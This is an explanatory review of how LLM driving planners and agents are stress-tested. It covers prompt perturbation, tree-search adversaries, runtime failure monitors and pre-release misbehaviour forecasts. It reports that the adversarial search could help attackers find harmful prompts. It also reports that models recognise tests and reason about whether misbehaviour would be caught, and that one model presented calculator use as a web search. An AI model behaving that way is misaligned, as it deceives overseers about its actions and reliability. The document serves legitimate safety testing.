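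The simulated faults cover only some of what can go wrong. An error of 0.2 metres hardly matters in a gap of 9.70 metres, but one of 0.2 metres per second squared matters a lot for accelerations, which were all below 1 in this scene. A missing sensor removes the same type of reading for every vehicle, so none of the 240 settings leaves out just one vehicle, such as the unseen motorcycle from the first section.

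### Changing prompts by hand

Before building the automatic search, Chakraborty and colleagues tried some of these changes by hand on four open models (DeepSeek-R1 14B, Qwen 3 8B, Dolphin 3.0 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). They recorded five drives by a conventional planner, asked each model for a decision at every step, then changed the descriptions and counted how often its decision changed.

DeepSeek and Qwen changed their decisions less often than Llama and Dolphin. Worked examples made Llama more consistent, and the aggressive instruction made DeepSeek less consistent. Shuffling the details had a drastic effect, whether or not the readings also contained noise.

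A decision that changes when the details are shuffled is the clearest evidence of a fault, because their order doesn't affect the traffic. A changed decision after a sensor is removed is harder to interpret. If the planner no longer knows the other cars' speeds, switching from "merge left" to "decelerate" may be the right response. Chakraborty and colleagues call such changes hallucinations, but a change alone doesn't meet the broad definition. All four models also ran at temperature 0.7, so some decisions would have changed even with the same prompt.

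The models also drove differently from one another without perturbations. DeepSeek drove very slowly under the conservative instruction. The aggressive instruction raised the average speed of every model except Qwen, which drove more aggressively when it had worked examples. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that testing one model as a stand-in for another is unreliable. An operator should therefore test the model that will drive.

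### Three measures of bad behaviour

The adversary uses a score for how badly the planner behaves under each setting. To compute it, the test collects five decisions from the planner under that setting and applies one of three measures of "undesirability".

The first is normalised entropy, which the section on repeated answers used for five sampled actions. The second, action diversity, is based on a product over the five actions:

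action diversity = product of (1 − *p*) over all actions / largest possible product

where *p* is the share of samples that choose an action. Suppose three samples are "decelerate", one is "merge left" and one is "merge right", so the counts are 3-1-1-0-0. The product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.256. The largest possible product, with five different actions, is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328, so the action diversity is 0.256 / 0.328 = 0.78.

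| Counts | Action diversity | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-0-0-0-0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-1-0-0-0 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 3-2-0-0-0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3-1-1-0-0 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 2-2-1-0-0 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2-1-1-1-0 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 1 | 1 |

The two measures rank the seven possible splits in the same order. Action diversity rises faster at first, so an even split between two actions scores nearly as badly as a split among three.

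The third measure is the negative of the average reward that the simulator gives for the five actions. The reward is

α × (speed − minimum speed) / (maximum speed − minimum speed) − β × collision

where α and β are weights. Suppose speeds range from 20 to 30 metres per second, α is 0.4 and β is 1. In the example above, each "decelerate" brings the car to 22 metres per second and earns 0.08. "Merge left" keeps it at 24 and earns 0.16, while "merge right" hits another car and earns 0.16 − 1 = −0.84. The average is −0.088, so the undesirability is 0.088.

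Only the third measure depends on whether the actions are good, and it requires an estimate of the reward, which testers may not have. Testers can compute entropy and action diversity from the planner's answers alone, but neither detects errors that the planner makes consistently.

### Searching the tree of changes

Testing all 240 settings takes 1,200 answers per scene, or 24,000 for 20 scenes. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the cost at $95 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices. Time can be a bigger obstacle. They left DeepSeek out of the search because it could take more than five minutes per decision, and they ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off for the same reason. At five minutes each, 24,000 decisions made one after another would take 83 days.

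To save queries, the adversary uses Monte Carlo tree search. Amoussou, Pallez and colleagues, in *Variable-Length Diverse Planning Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe it as a planning method that concentrates on the most promising solutions and grows its tree by random sampling. Here each branch of the tree is a change to the prompt, and each node is the setting that results from the changes so far. The search repeats these steps:

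1. Start at the top and follow existing branches, preferring those that have earned high rewards or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new branch, such as "remove speeds".
3. Write five prompts with the new setting, get one decision for each, and compute the undesirability. If the search has already tested this setting, it reuses the stored decisions.
4. Continue with further changes, often chosen at random, until the path reaches its maximum length.
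5. Add up the rewards along the path and update the average for every branch on it.

A common rule for step 1 picks the branch with the highest value of

average reward + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to the node, *n* is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and *c* controls how much it explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a node 12 times. "Remove speeds" has averaged 0.5 over eight tries and "add noise" 0.4 over four. Their values are 1.06 and 1.19, so the search tries "add noise" next, although it has earned less so far. Chakraborty and colleagues use a variant called progressive widening, which limits how many different branches the search opens at a node until it has visited that node often enough.

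The reward for each change is the increase in undesirability. If normalised entropy goes from 0 to 0.31 after the first change, then up to 0.59 and down to 0.42, the three rewards are 0.31, 0.28 and −0.17. They add up to 0.42, the entropy at the end of the path. An increase in entropy that a later change reverses therefore adds nothing to the adversary's total reward.

Several paths can lead to the same setting, because removing positions and then speeds has the same result as removing them in the reverse order. Chakraborty and colleagues count 17,320 possible paths, but their formula includes paths that remove all four types of reading, which their rule forbids. Excluding those leaves 12,232. Either way, storing the decisions for each setting saves many queries.

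### What the searches found

Chakraborty and colleagues ran the search on 20 scenes each for Llama, Dolphin and Qwen. They took the scenes from ten recorded drives and chose those whose descriptions differed most from the rest. The selection covers varied traffic, but rare situations are probably more common in it than on the road.

They compared a full search of the 240 settings with two shorter searches that each tested about 60. The "deep" search ran for 64 rounds and could make up to seven changes in a row, while the "shallow" search ran for 100 rounds and could make up to five. The table shows the share of tested settings in which the five decisions included more than two different actions.

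| Measure guiding the search | Search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action diversity | full | 60% | 52% | 24% |
| | deep | 63% | 51% | 20% |
| | shallow | 61% | 49% | 20% |
| Entropy | full | 61% | 53% | 24% |
| | deep | 64% | 54% | 18% |
| | shallow | 61% | 51% | 27% |
| Negative reward | deep | 63% | – | 18% |
| | shallow | 60% | – | 21% |

Qwen wavered under far fewer settings than the other two models. Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that searching a quarter of the settings is efficient, because it produces much the same results as the full search.

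The table only partly supports the second conclusion. It is good evidence that a small sample represents the whole, but it gives no evidence that tree search beats random selection. A random selection of 60 settings would, on average, contain the same share of wavering ones as all 240. A search that was good at finding wavering settings should have a clearly higher share, but the shorter searches mostly stay within a few points of the full one. With only 64 or 100 rounds, the search may not have had time to concentrate on the promising branches. The later version of the paper sets up a more direct comparison, with two kinds of random search on Qwen and about 120 settings per scene.

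The searches also found settings that made the planner switch from consistently choosing one action to consistently choosing another. Repeating only the original prompt would never reveal these switches. If all five decisions are "decelerate" under one setting and all five are "accelerate" under another, the entropy is zero for each setting but 1 bit when the ten decisions are pooled. Full searches found more of these switches than shorter ones.

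Across Qwen's 20 scenes, the pooled entropy in the shallow search ranged from 0.93 to 2.09 bits, with a median of 1.80, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five actions. In the scene with the highest entropy, another vehicle was merging close to the car, and Qwen alternated between merging left to make room and decelerating. Removing positions or speeds made its choices vary more, while adding noise led to settings where they varied less. In the scene with the lowest entropy, the car was in the rightmost lane with another vehicle ahead to its left, and Qwen decelerated in every setting.

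### One change at a time

In one dangerous scene, Llama was about equally likely to accelerate or decelerate. Chakraborty and colleagues list the individual changes that most raised or lowered its action diversity.

| Setting before the change | Change | Diversity before | Diversity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conservative, no examples, shuffled | remove lanes | 0 | 0.94 |
| conservative, no examples, shuffled | add noise | 0 | 0.78 |
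| aggressive, no accelerations | remove positions | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| conservative, no examples | shuffle | 0.87 | 0 |
| aggressive, no examples, no accelerations, noise | remove lanes | 0.87 | 0 |
| aggressive, no positions, no accelerations, noise | remove lanes | 0.78 | 0 |

Removing lane details made Llama's answers vary in the first row and stop varying in the last two. The effect depends on the rest of the prompt, so testers could miss it if they try each change on its own.

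The change in the last row leaves only noisy speed readings in the description. Llama chose "accelerate" all five times, although it no longer had any information about whether a car was in front. A search guided by entropy or action diversity gives this setting the best possible score. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour should therefore also check settings where the decisions are unanimous, especially those that give the model little information.

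Some of the large swings are probably due to chance, because each score rests on only five decisions. Suppose a planner chooses "decelerate" with probability 0.8 and two other actions with probability 0.1 each, and none of the 240 settings changes these probabilities. All three actions will still appear in five samples about 15 percent of the time, so around 35 settings will seem to make the planner's decisions inconsistent. A search for the worst settings will pick out many of these chance results. Testers can guard against this by sampling new decisions at the worst settings before acting on the findings.

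### Using the stored results while driving

A stored tree contains the planner's decisions for one frozen scene under many settings. Chakraborty and colleagues first tested whether these results apply to new traffic. At each of about 55 moments in five new drives, they used the settings that had produced the lowest and highest entropy in the stored trees. The entropy of the new decisions shifted in the expected direction for all three models, most clearly for Qwen, so at least some of the settings affect entropy in other scenes too.

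They then used the trees to predict whether the planner would waver:

1. Find the stored scene most similar to the current traffic.
2. Take the five settings with the lowest entropy in that scene's tree.
3. Pool the decisions stored under those settings and compute their entropy. If it exceeds a threshold, predict that the planner will waver now.

For example, if the pool contains 20 "decelerate" and 5 "idle", its normalised entropy is 0.31. That is below a threshold of 0.4, so the prediction is that the planner will be steady.

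To check the prediction, they ran the planner on the current traffic with the same five settings and counted it as wavering if it chose three or more different actions. An operator with time for all these queries can measure wavering directly instead of predicting it. The stored trees are useful when there is no time, since the lookup requires no queries to the planner.

The table gives the results for trees built with action diversity. The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are consistent with 33 test moments for Llama, 60 for Dolphin and 45 for Qwen.

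| Planner | Search | Moments with wavering | AUROC | False positive rate | False alarms among steady moments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | full | 84.8% | 0.642 | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| | deep | 87.8% | 0.469 | 75.0% | 3 of 4 |
| | shallow | 90.9% | 0.516 | 66.6% | 2 of 3 |
| Dolphin | full | 76.6% | 0.586 | 0% | 0 of 14 |
| | deep | 68.3% | 0.498 | 36.8% | 7 of 19 |
| | shallow | 86.6% | 0.572 | 37.5% | 3 of 8 |
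| Qwen | full | 35.5% | 0.698 | 10.3% | 3 of 29 |
| | deep | 33.3% | 0.866 | 13.3% | 4 of 30 |
| | shallow | 37.7% | 0.652 | 10.7% | 3 of 28 |

Trees built with entropy ranged even more widely, from an AUROC of 0.879 with a false positive rate of 16.6 percent to an AUROC of 0.450 with a false positive rate of 100 percent.

The predictions were useful for Qwen, modest for Dolphin and close to guessing for Llama with either of the shorter searches. The false-positive rates are imprecise because Llama and Dolphin wavered at most moments, which left few steady ones to estimate from. The rate of 100 percent probably comes from three steady moments, all of which raised an alarm. No false alarms in five steady moments is compatible with a true rate of up to 45 percent. Even for Qwen, 4 false alarms in 30 steady moments could mean a true rate from about 4 to 31 percent. The uncertainty is probably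 larger than these ranges suggest, because moments from the same drive resemble each other.

A false positive rate of zero does not by itself show that a detector works, since a detector that never raises an alarm has the same rate. An operator would also need to know what share of the wavering moments the threshold catches.

Comparing the full, deep and shallow searches is also risky. Each uses its own five settings to determine whether the planner wavered, so the labels differ as well as the predictions. Qwen's AUROC was higher with the deep search (0.866) than with the full search (0.698), but with only 45 moments and different labels, this does not mean that searching less works better.

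At one decision per second, Qwen with the deep search would cause about 320 false alarms an hour, too many to hand each one over to a person.

The table mainly measures how well the trees predict wavering. It counts a planner that hesitates between two safe actions and a third as a case to catch, and one that steadily accelerates towards a truck as harmless. The AUROC of 0.866 for wavering is therefore weak evidence of how well the trees would predict crashes.

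### Prompts that changed how the car drove

In a more direct test, Chakraborty and colleagues let Qwen drive for ten episodes while a program rewrote its prompts. At each step, the program used the stored trees to choose a setting with either low undesirability, which should help, or high undesirability, which should hurt.

The two kinds of prompt made no clear difference to the rewards Qwen earned while driving, whether the trees used entropy or action diversity. Choosing prompts that made the planner more consistent therefore did not noticeably improve its driving. Ten episodes are few, but this is the study's best evidence on whether inconsistency affects driving outcomes, and it gives an operator little reason to treat consistency as a sign of safety.

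When the trees used the simulator's reward, the prompts that should have helped earned high rewards at individual steps but led to crashes because the car drove too fast. The reward formula may explain this. With the weights used earlier, accelerating from 24 to 26 metres per second earns 0.24, while decelerating to 22 earns 0.08. If the car would hit the truck only three seconds later, the frozen scene contains no collision, so "accelerate" scores higher. Testers could avoid this by simulating several seconds after each decision and counting the crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues mention the frequency of critical failures as a possible measure, but they did not use it for these trees.

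The prompts that were expected to do harm did not consistently cause crashes. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the small number of stored scenes, since 20 may not include one similar enough to the new traffic. They expect a larger collection to help. Later work has studied how well test results carry over to deployment.

### Landers, crowds and likely faults

The method also works when the simulator is random. Chakraborty and colleagues applied it to Qwen piloting a simulated lunar lander in random gusts of wind. In one scene, removing the lander's position consistently led to poor rewards. A developer choosing sensors for such a lander could conclude that position readings need a backup.

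They also tested a robot that crosses a room with 20 simulated people. The robot chooses a velocity instead of picking from a menu, so they could not count how often it chose each option. They measured undesirability as the average distance between the sampled velocities. If two samples are (0.7, 0.7) and a third is (−0.7, 0.7), the three pairwise distances are 0, 1.4 and 1.4, and the average is 0.93. In this test the adversary could also remove people from the description, which is much closer to the case of the unseen motorcycle.

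All the tests used text descriptions, although Chakraborty and colleagues expect that the method could extend to models that accept images. The adversary also treated all sensors as equally likely to fail. On a real car, losing all position data may be so rare that the result for that setting hardly matters, while speed readings may drop out briefly every day. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest changing the reward to penalise unlikely faults, so that the adversary would look for failures the operator can expect to meet.

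If testing shows that a planner acts randomly without speed readings, the suggested remedies are to switch to a safer controller when those readings fail, or to train the model further if its weights are available. The search used in testing works on commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, so attackers could also use it to find prompts that cause harmful behaviour.

### Is the planner at fault, or the test?

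A planner may do badly in a stress test because the task has become impossible. If all positions are missing, no driver can reliably judge a gap. Chakraborty and colleagues used a conventional planner as a control under normal conditions, but not in their perturbed tests.

*Alpha* (2026) shows how a control can help interpret a stress test. It introduced faults into simulated robot-arm tasks and ran a language model and a scripted planner from the same starting conditions. The script succeeded in 64 percent of 75 episodes and the language model in 44 percent. In the 60 episodes without corrupted planner output, including those with physical faults, both succeeded in the same 33. The entire difference came from the other 15, in which the fault corrupted the planner's output and the script always succeeded while the language model never did.

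Without the script, a tester might have blamed the language model for the 27 failures in the other 60 episodes. *Alpha* goes too far in concluding that the model has no reasoning deficit under physical faults. When two very different planners succeed and fail in exactly the same episodes, the faults may have determined the outcome regardless of the planner, and such a test cannot reveal a difference in reasoning.

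Another way to test a planner is to change only details that should not affect its decisions. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) automatically searches for new names for the objects and actions in a planning problem. A conventional solver gives the same plan whatever the names are, so the problem stays as hard as before. The search found names that made even strong language-model planners fail. For highway driving, the closest equivalent is to shuffle the vehicles in the planner's input, since a good driver would choose the same action either way.

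*AgentPerturb* (2026) compared perturbed runs of tool-using agents with matching normal runs. Where the corrupted information entered mattered more than how it was corrupted, and agents often passed it on without any sign that they had recognised the problem. Some runs that still succeeded needed much more computation. A tester who records only success or failure would miss this extra computation, which could make a car's decision arrive too late.

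More severe conditions do not always make a planner worse. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents navigating a map, varying one difficulty at a time. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect when the test moved it to a new place every ten steps, but did worse at some intermediate frequencies. Gemini 3 Pro did better when a moderate part of the map was hidden, while GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply with even small to moderate hidden parts. A planner that passes at the highest noise level may still fail at a lower one, so testers need to try several levels. Testing three noise levels on the highway instead of one would double the settings from 240 to 480.

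## Predicting runtime failures from earlier tests

After testing the highway driver in a simulator, an operator knows some of the situations it handles badly. If the car then meets a similar situation on the road, a program could look up the stored results and raise an alarm before the car acts. This works only if four premises hold:

1. Coverage: the tests include situations like those the car will meet.
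2. Similarity: a program can measure how closely two situations resemble each other.
3. Shared failure: a planner that fails in one situation tends to fail in similar ones.
4. Unchanged behaviour: the deployed planner acts as it did in the tests.

Chakraborty and colleagues used stored trees to predict wavering. Their method depended on all four premises, so their mixed results don't show which one was wrong.

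### A map of an agent's failures

*Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes HalMit, a monitor that searches for questions an agent answers wrongly, stores them, and later flags new questions that resemble them. It needs only the agent's text. Each stored set of questions covers one agent and one subject, because the semantic entropy of Llama 3.1-8B's answers differed a lot between subjects such as law and nutrition but was fairly stable within each.

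HalMit builds the map in five steps:

1. It sends the agent ten random questions on the subject.
2. GPT-4 judges whether each answer contains a hallucination, and a person reviews the judgements in which it has less than 60 percent confidence.
3. HalMit stores each failed question and its answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
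4. Another model writes new questions. It can make an old question more specific, move to a parallel case or broaden it. From a question about whether people landed on the moon in 1969, it might move to the technology behind the landing, to comparable events in space exploration, or to how one can check such accounts.
5. The search continues until 60 percent of all answers contain hallucinations.

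A small network learns which kind of rewriting to use, mainly by being rewarded for raising the semantic entropy of the agent's answers. The search therefore moves towards questions on which the agent's answers vary, and may overlook errors that the agent makes consistently.

To check a new question, HalMit computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every stored failure, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If at least three stored failures have a similarity above 0.8, HalMit averages the three closest, weighted by similarity, and flags the question if its similarity to this average is also above 0.8. Otherwise, it samples several answers and flags the question if their semantic entropy exceeds a threshold. In the written description, this threshold is the entropy of the closest stored failure. In the pseudocode,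 it is the highest entropy in the database, which would flag fewer questions.

The averaging step never changes the result, because if three similarities are above 0.8, the similarity to their weighted average is also always above 0.8. For example, if the three similarities are 0.86, 0.84 and 0.81, the similarity to their weighted average is at least 0.837. The first part of the rule therefore amounts to checking whether three stored failures are close enough.

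Liu and colleagues compared HalMit with SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers. The table gives the AUROC for agents built on Llama 3.1-8B.

| Subject | HalMit | SelfCheckGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical treatment | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Medical inheritance | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| New York City | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Modern history | 0.84 | 0.78 |

With Llama 2-7B, the advantage was between 0 and 0.06. These gains are modest, and it is unclear how much the map contributes to them, because HalMit falls back on semantic entropy whenever a question is far from the stored failures and the comparison does not include semantic entropy alone. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference answer. All the tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters and covered only questions and answers, so they don't show how well such a map would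 work for actions.

### Situations that the tests leave out

HalMit stops searching when enough answers are wrong, so it can stop before it has covered the subject. If a similar search for the highway driver found a failure at some roadworks and kept writing variants of it, it could reach a 60 percent failure rate without ever trying fog. A new description far from every stored failure may therefore be one the planner handles well or one that nobody tested.

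A planner can also pass many tests and still fail often on the road. If it passes 1,000 randomly chosen scenes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, because the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At 3,600 decisions an hour, that would mean about 11 failures an hour. This limit holds only if the test scenes come from the same distribution as the traffic on the road.

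Failures that testers create can also differ from those that arise naturally. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, fitted monitors to normal runs of tool-using agents, so that unusual text, tool calls or timing would raise an alarm. When the test made agents repeat themselves, the main monitor caught between 48 and 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The monitors did worse on natural failures. They caught only one of three fabrications, and their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, though these figures are imprecise because there were few natural failures.

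### Similar descriptions that need opposite actions

Suppose the planner receives these two descriptions:

- "You are in the middle lane at 25 m/s. The car ahead is 30 metres away, travelling at 18 m/s."
- "You are in the middle lane at 25 m/s. The car ahead is 30 metres away, travelling at 32 m/s."

In the first scene, the gap closes at 7 metres per second and the cars will collide in about four seconds, so the planner should decelerate. In the second, the gap grows at 7 metres per second, so the planner can accelerate. The texts differ in one number, so a general embedding model will probably place them very close together. If the planner once accelerated wrongly in the first scene, a monitor like HalMit could raise a false alarm when the planner accelerates correctly in the second. The monitor could also miss a repeat of an earlier failure if the vehicles are listed in a different order,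 which changes the text but not the traffic.

In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much behaviour can change between similar prompts. They started from 500 questions about supplied source texts. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B edited and answered the questions, and Llama 3.1-8B scored each answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100. Mistral-7B used the scores to edit the questions further, and the search kept the version of each question that produced the worst answer.

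The average cosine similarity between original and edited prompts was 0.72 to 0.85, depending on the topic and type of error, a range that includes HalMit's threshold. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for claims the source did not support, and from 29 to 79 for errors of interpretation or reasoning. Some edits changed the task. An expert found that 43 of 50 edited prompts were still answerable from the source, but only 35 of those did not also request outside information. The results show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way. They don't show how often an ordinary small change has such an effect, because the search looked for the worst cases.

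For driving, an operator can instead compare the measurements behind the text, such as lane, gap and closing speed. The two scenes above differ greatly on these measurements, because one has a collision four seconds away and the other has none. Someone still has to decide which measurements matter and how much. A motorcycle that the sensors missed will also be absent from both the measurements and the text.

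### Do similar situations fail alike?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *PROBELLM* that failures form recurring groups. Their system, ProbeLLM, uses a tree search that alternates between trying new topics and writing variants of questions it has already tried. It uses only questions whose answers can be verified by software or a web search. A clustering program then groups the failures, and a language model describes what each group has in common.

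For Llama 3.1-8B, this produced 19 groups with an average of about 13 failures each, while failures on existing benchmarks formed only 4 groups. But across five models, the clustering left between 32 and 51 percent of failures ungrouped as noise. A monitor that relies on nearby past failures would probably have trouble predicting these isolated cases.

Huang and colleagues also had to change what the embeddings represent. Embeddings of the question alone group failures by topic, so two unrelated mistakes in nuclear physics can end up in the same group. ProbeLLM therefore adds a description of the error to each question before embedding it. A runtime monitor can't do this, because it runs before anyone knows whether there is an error. It can embed the traffic description together with the proposed action, which would at least separate a risky "accelerate" from a harmless "decelerate" in the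 same scene.

ProbeLLM looks for where a group of failures ends by pairing failures at its edge with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. HalMit stores only failures, so it lacks this information. For the highway driver, an operator could store both kinds of result and look at the ten tests most similar to the current situation. An alarm makes sense if the planner failed eight of them, but if it failed only one, it usually handles such traffic.

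A stored failure may also depend on the model more than on the situation. Lee and colleagues took 200 prompts that they had edited to mislead Mistral-7B and gave them to four other models. The prompts were about equally hard for all five, and each model scored 80 or more on 107 to 114 of them. But the models failed on different prompts. The rank correlation between two models' scores was only 0.04 to 0.19, depending on the pair.

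If the models failed independently, two models with failure rates of 54 to 57 percent would both fail on about 37 to 40 percent of the prompts where at least one failed. The actual overlap was 40 to 47 percent. All five models failed on 20 prompts, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Errors by the judge and random variation in the answers lower the correlations, so the models may share somewhat more weaknesses than these figures suggest.

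An operator can use another model's stress-test results to estimate roughly how fragile a new planner is, but not to decide which situations should trigger an alarm.

### Counting how runs become unsafe

An operator can describe each moment of a run with a few yes-or-no facts and count what followed in past runs, which avoids comparing texts. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) describe such a monitor in *ProbGuard*, earlier named Pro2Guard. An expert chooses facts that matter for safety, such as whether the gap ahead is short, and each combination of answers is a state. Like the chain of situations in the section on whole runs, ProbGuard uses counts of past moves between states to calculate the chance of an outcome, in this case that the run will stay safe. It raises an alarm if that chance falls below a threshold.

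Suppose the highway driver has three states: a safe gap, a short gap and a collision. The operator has recorded what happened one second after each of 1,200 moments.

| State now | Safe gap next | Short gap next | Collision next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe gap | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Short gap | 60 | 120 | 20 |

Let *a* be the chance of avoiding a collision when starting from a safe gap, and *b* the chance when starting from a short one. Both start at 1, and each additional second changes them as follows:

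new *a* = 0.95 × old *a* + 0.05 × old *b*

new *b* = 0.30 × old *a* + 0.60 × old *b*

Over one second, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.90. Over five seconds, *a* is 0.97 and *b* is 0.76. With a threshold of 0.8 and a five-second horizon, the alarm sounds as soon as the gap becomes short, even though the chance of a collision in the next second is only 10 percent. The time limit matters because this example has no safe end to the drive, so without a limit both *a* and *b* would fall to zero.

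The table contains no direct move from a safe gap to a collision, but that doesn't make one impossible. ProbGuard can allow for this by adding 1 to the count of every move that could physically happen. The estimated chance of a sudden collision is then 1 in 1,003 instead of zero.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and does not use a language model. They learned the probabilities for each scenario from 30 runs. The table shows the average warning time before a crash in the two collision scenarios, and the share of safe drives in which the monitor raised a false alarm.

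| Alarm if the chance of staying safe is below | Warning, first scenario | Warning, second scenario | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 0% |
| 50% | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The paper highlights a 38.66-second warning, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the warning is of little use. The lowest threshold produced no false alarms, but in one scenario it gave only a third of a second of warning, which is too short for a person to react.

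In a simulated household, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 41 percent of runs and completed 59 percent of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90 percent reduced unsafe runs to 3 percent, but also reduced completed tasks to 10 percent. Adding a warning to its prompt instead reduced unsafe runs to 14 percent and completed tasks to 48 percent.

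Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. To be 95 percent sure that the estimated chance of staying safe was within 10 percentage points of the true chance, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues would have needed between 185 and 1,016 driving runs. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects what happens next. If the states record the gap but not whether the road is wet, more runs will make the average over wet and dry roads more precise, but the alarm will still come too late in the rain.

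### A planner that changes after the tests

A monitor fitted to one model can fail on another. Dubey fitted a monitor to normal runs of Qwen2.5-7B and then used it on Llama 3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. Its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, and it raised alarms on 75 percent of the normal runs. Refitting it on Llama's runs raised the AUROC to 0.89. The monitor used token probabilities where they were available, but removing them made no difference in four of the datasets, so an operator with black-box access would probably see the same problem.

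Updating a commercial model is usually a smaller change than switching to another company's model, but it can still make stored test results obsolete. Huang and colleagues compared successive GPT and Mistral models and found that some weaknesses persisted across versions, while others shrank to specialised topics such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels. Predictions based on an older version's failures can therefore include problems that the new version no longer has.

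Before reusing a map, an operator should rerun both stored failures and stored successes on the new version. Rerunning only the failures would show improvements but miss situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

### Planners that recognise a test

An unchanged model may act differently on the road than in tests if it can tell when it is being tested. If a planner drives carefully only during tests, the results will overstate its safety. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), earlier research by the company and others found that models are often aware of being tested. In some cases, the models wrote in their reasoning about what an evaluator might like, or whether anyone would catch their misbehaviour.

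OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify records as tests or real use. It labelled almost all records from conventional test collections as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. When OpenAI replayed real conversations and had a model write new replies, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations as tests. This measures whether a model can identify a test when prompted, but doesn't prove that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour. OpenAI also searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests and oversight, and found similar rates in real and replayed conversations.

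In tests of the highway driver, round numbers or an unlikely series of emergencies may show that a scene is invented. An operator who has recorded traffic descriptions from real drives can replay those instead, changing only what the test requires.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI also used replayed conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. After release, they ran the same count on real conversations and compared the rates. They fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, although they had updated their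 method after its release.

Across several GPT-5 models, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. In 13 cases, the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between versions and the forecasts could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused misbehaviour before. The forecasts predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in 7.

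A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was more useful in the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8. More than half of the rates changed this much between versions, which is another reason not to rely on old tests.

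The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

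Companies without private records can also make such forecasts. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data.

An operator could similarly replay recorded traffic with a new driving planner before letting it control a car. Replaying single decisions would not show how the planner's actions change the traffic it meets next, the same problem that weakens conformal guarantees. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns of conversation, but a driving decision affects the next situation more directly than a turn of conversation does. Replay would also give a single failure rate across all decisions, which helps the operator decide whether to deploy the planner but not whether to trust its next lane change.

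Replaying conversations can't measure very rare failures either. In OpenAI's experiments, the limit was about one failure in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from prompts that rarely cause a failure. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given bad output, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. If *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* prompts, then −log *p* tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

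Suppose the worst of 100 traffic scenes makes the planner choose a dangerous action 1 percent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 scenes does so 5 percent of the time. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous action, −ln *p* falls from 4.61 to 3.00, which means it is multiplied by 0.65. If each further tenfold increase in scenes multiplies it by 0.65 again, it falls to 1.95 and then 1.27. The forecast is therefore 14 percent for the worst of 10,000 scenes and 28 percent for the worst of 100,000.

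Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The researchers checked the forecasts against more prompts from the same generator, not against real use.

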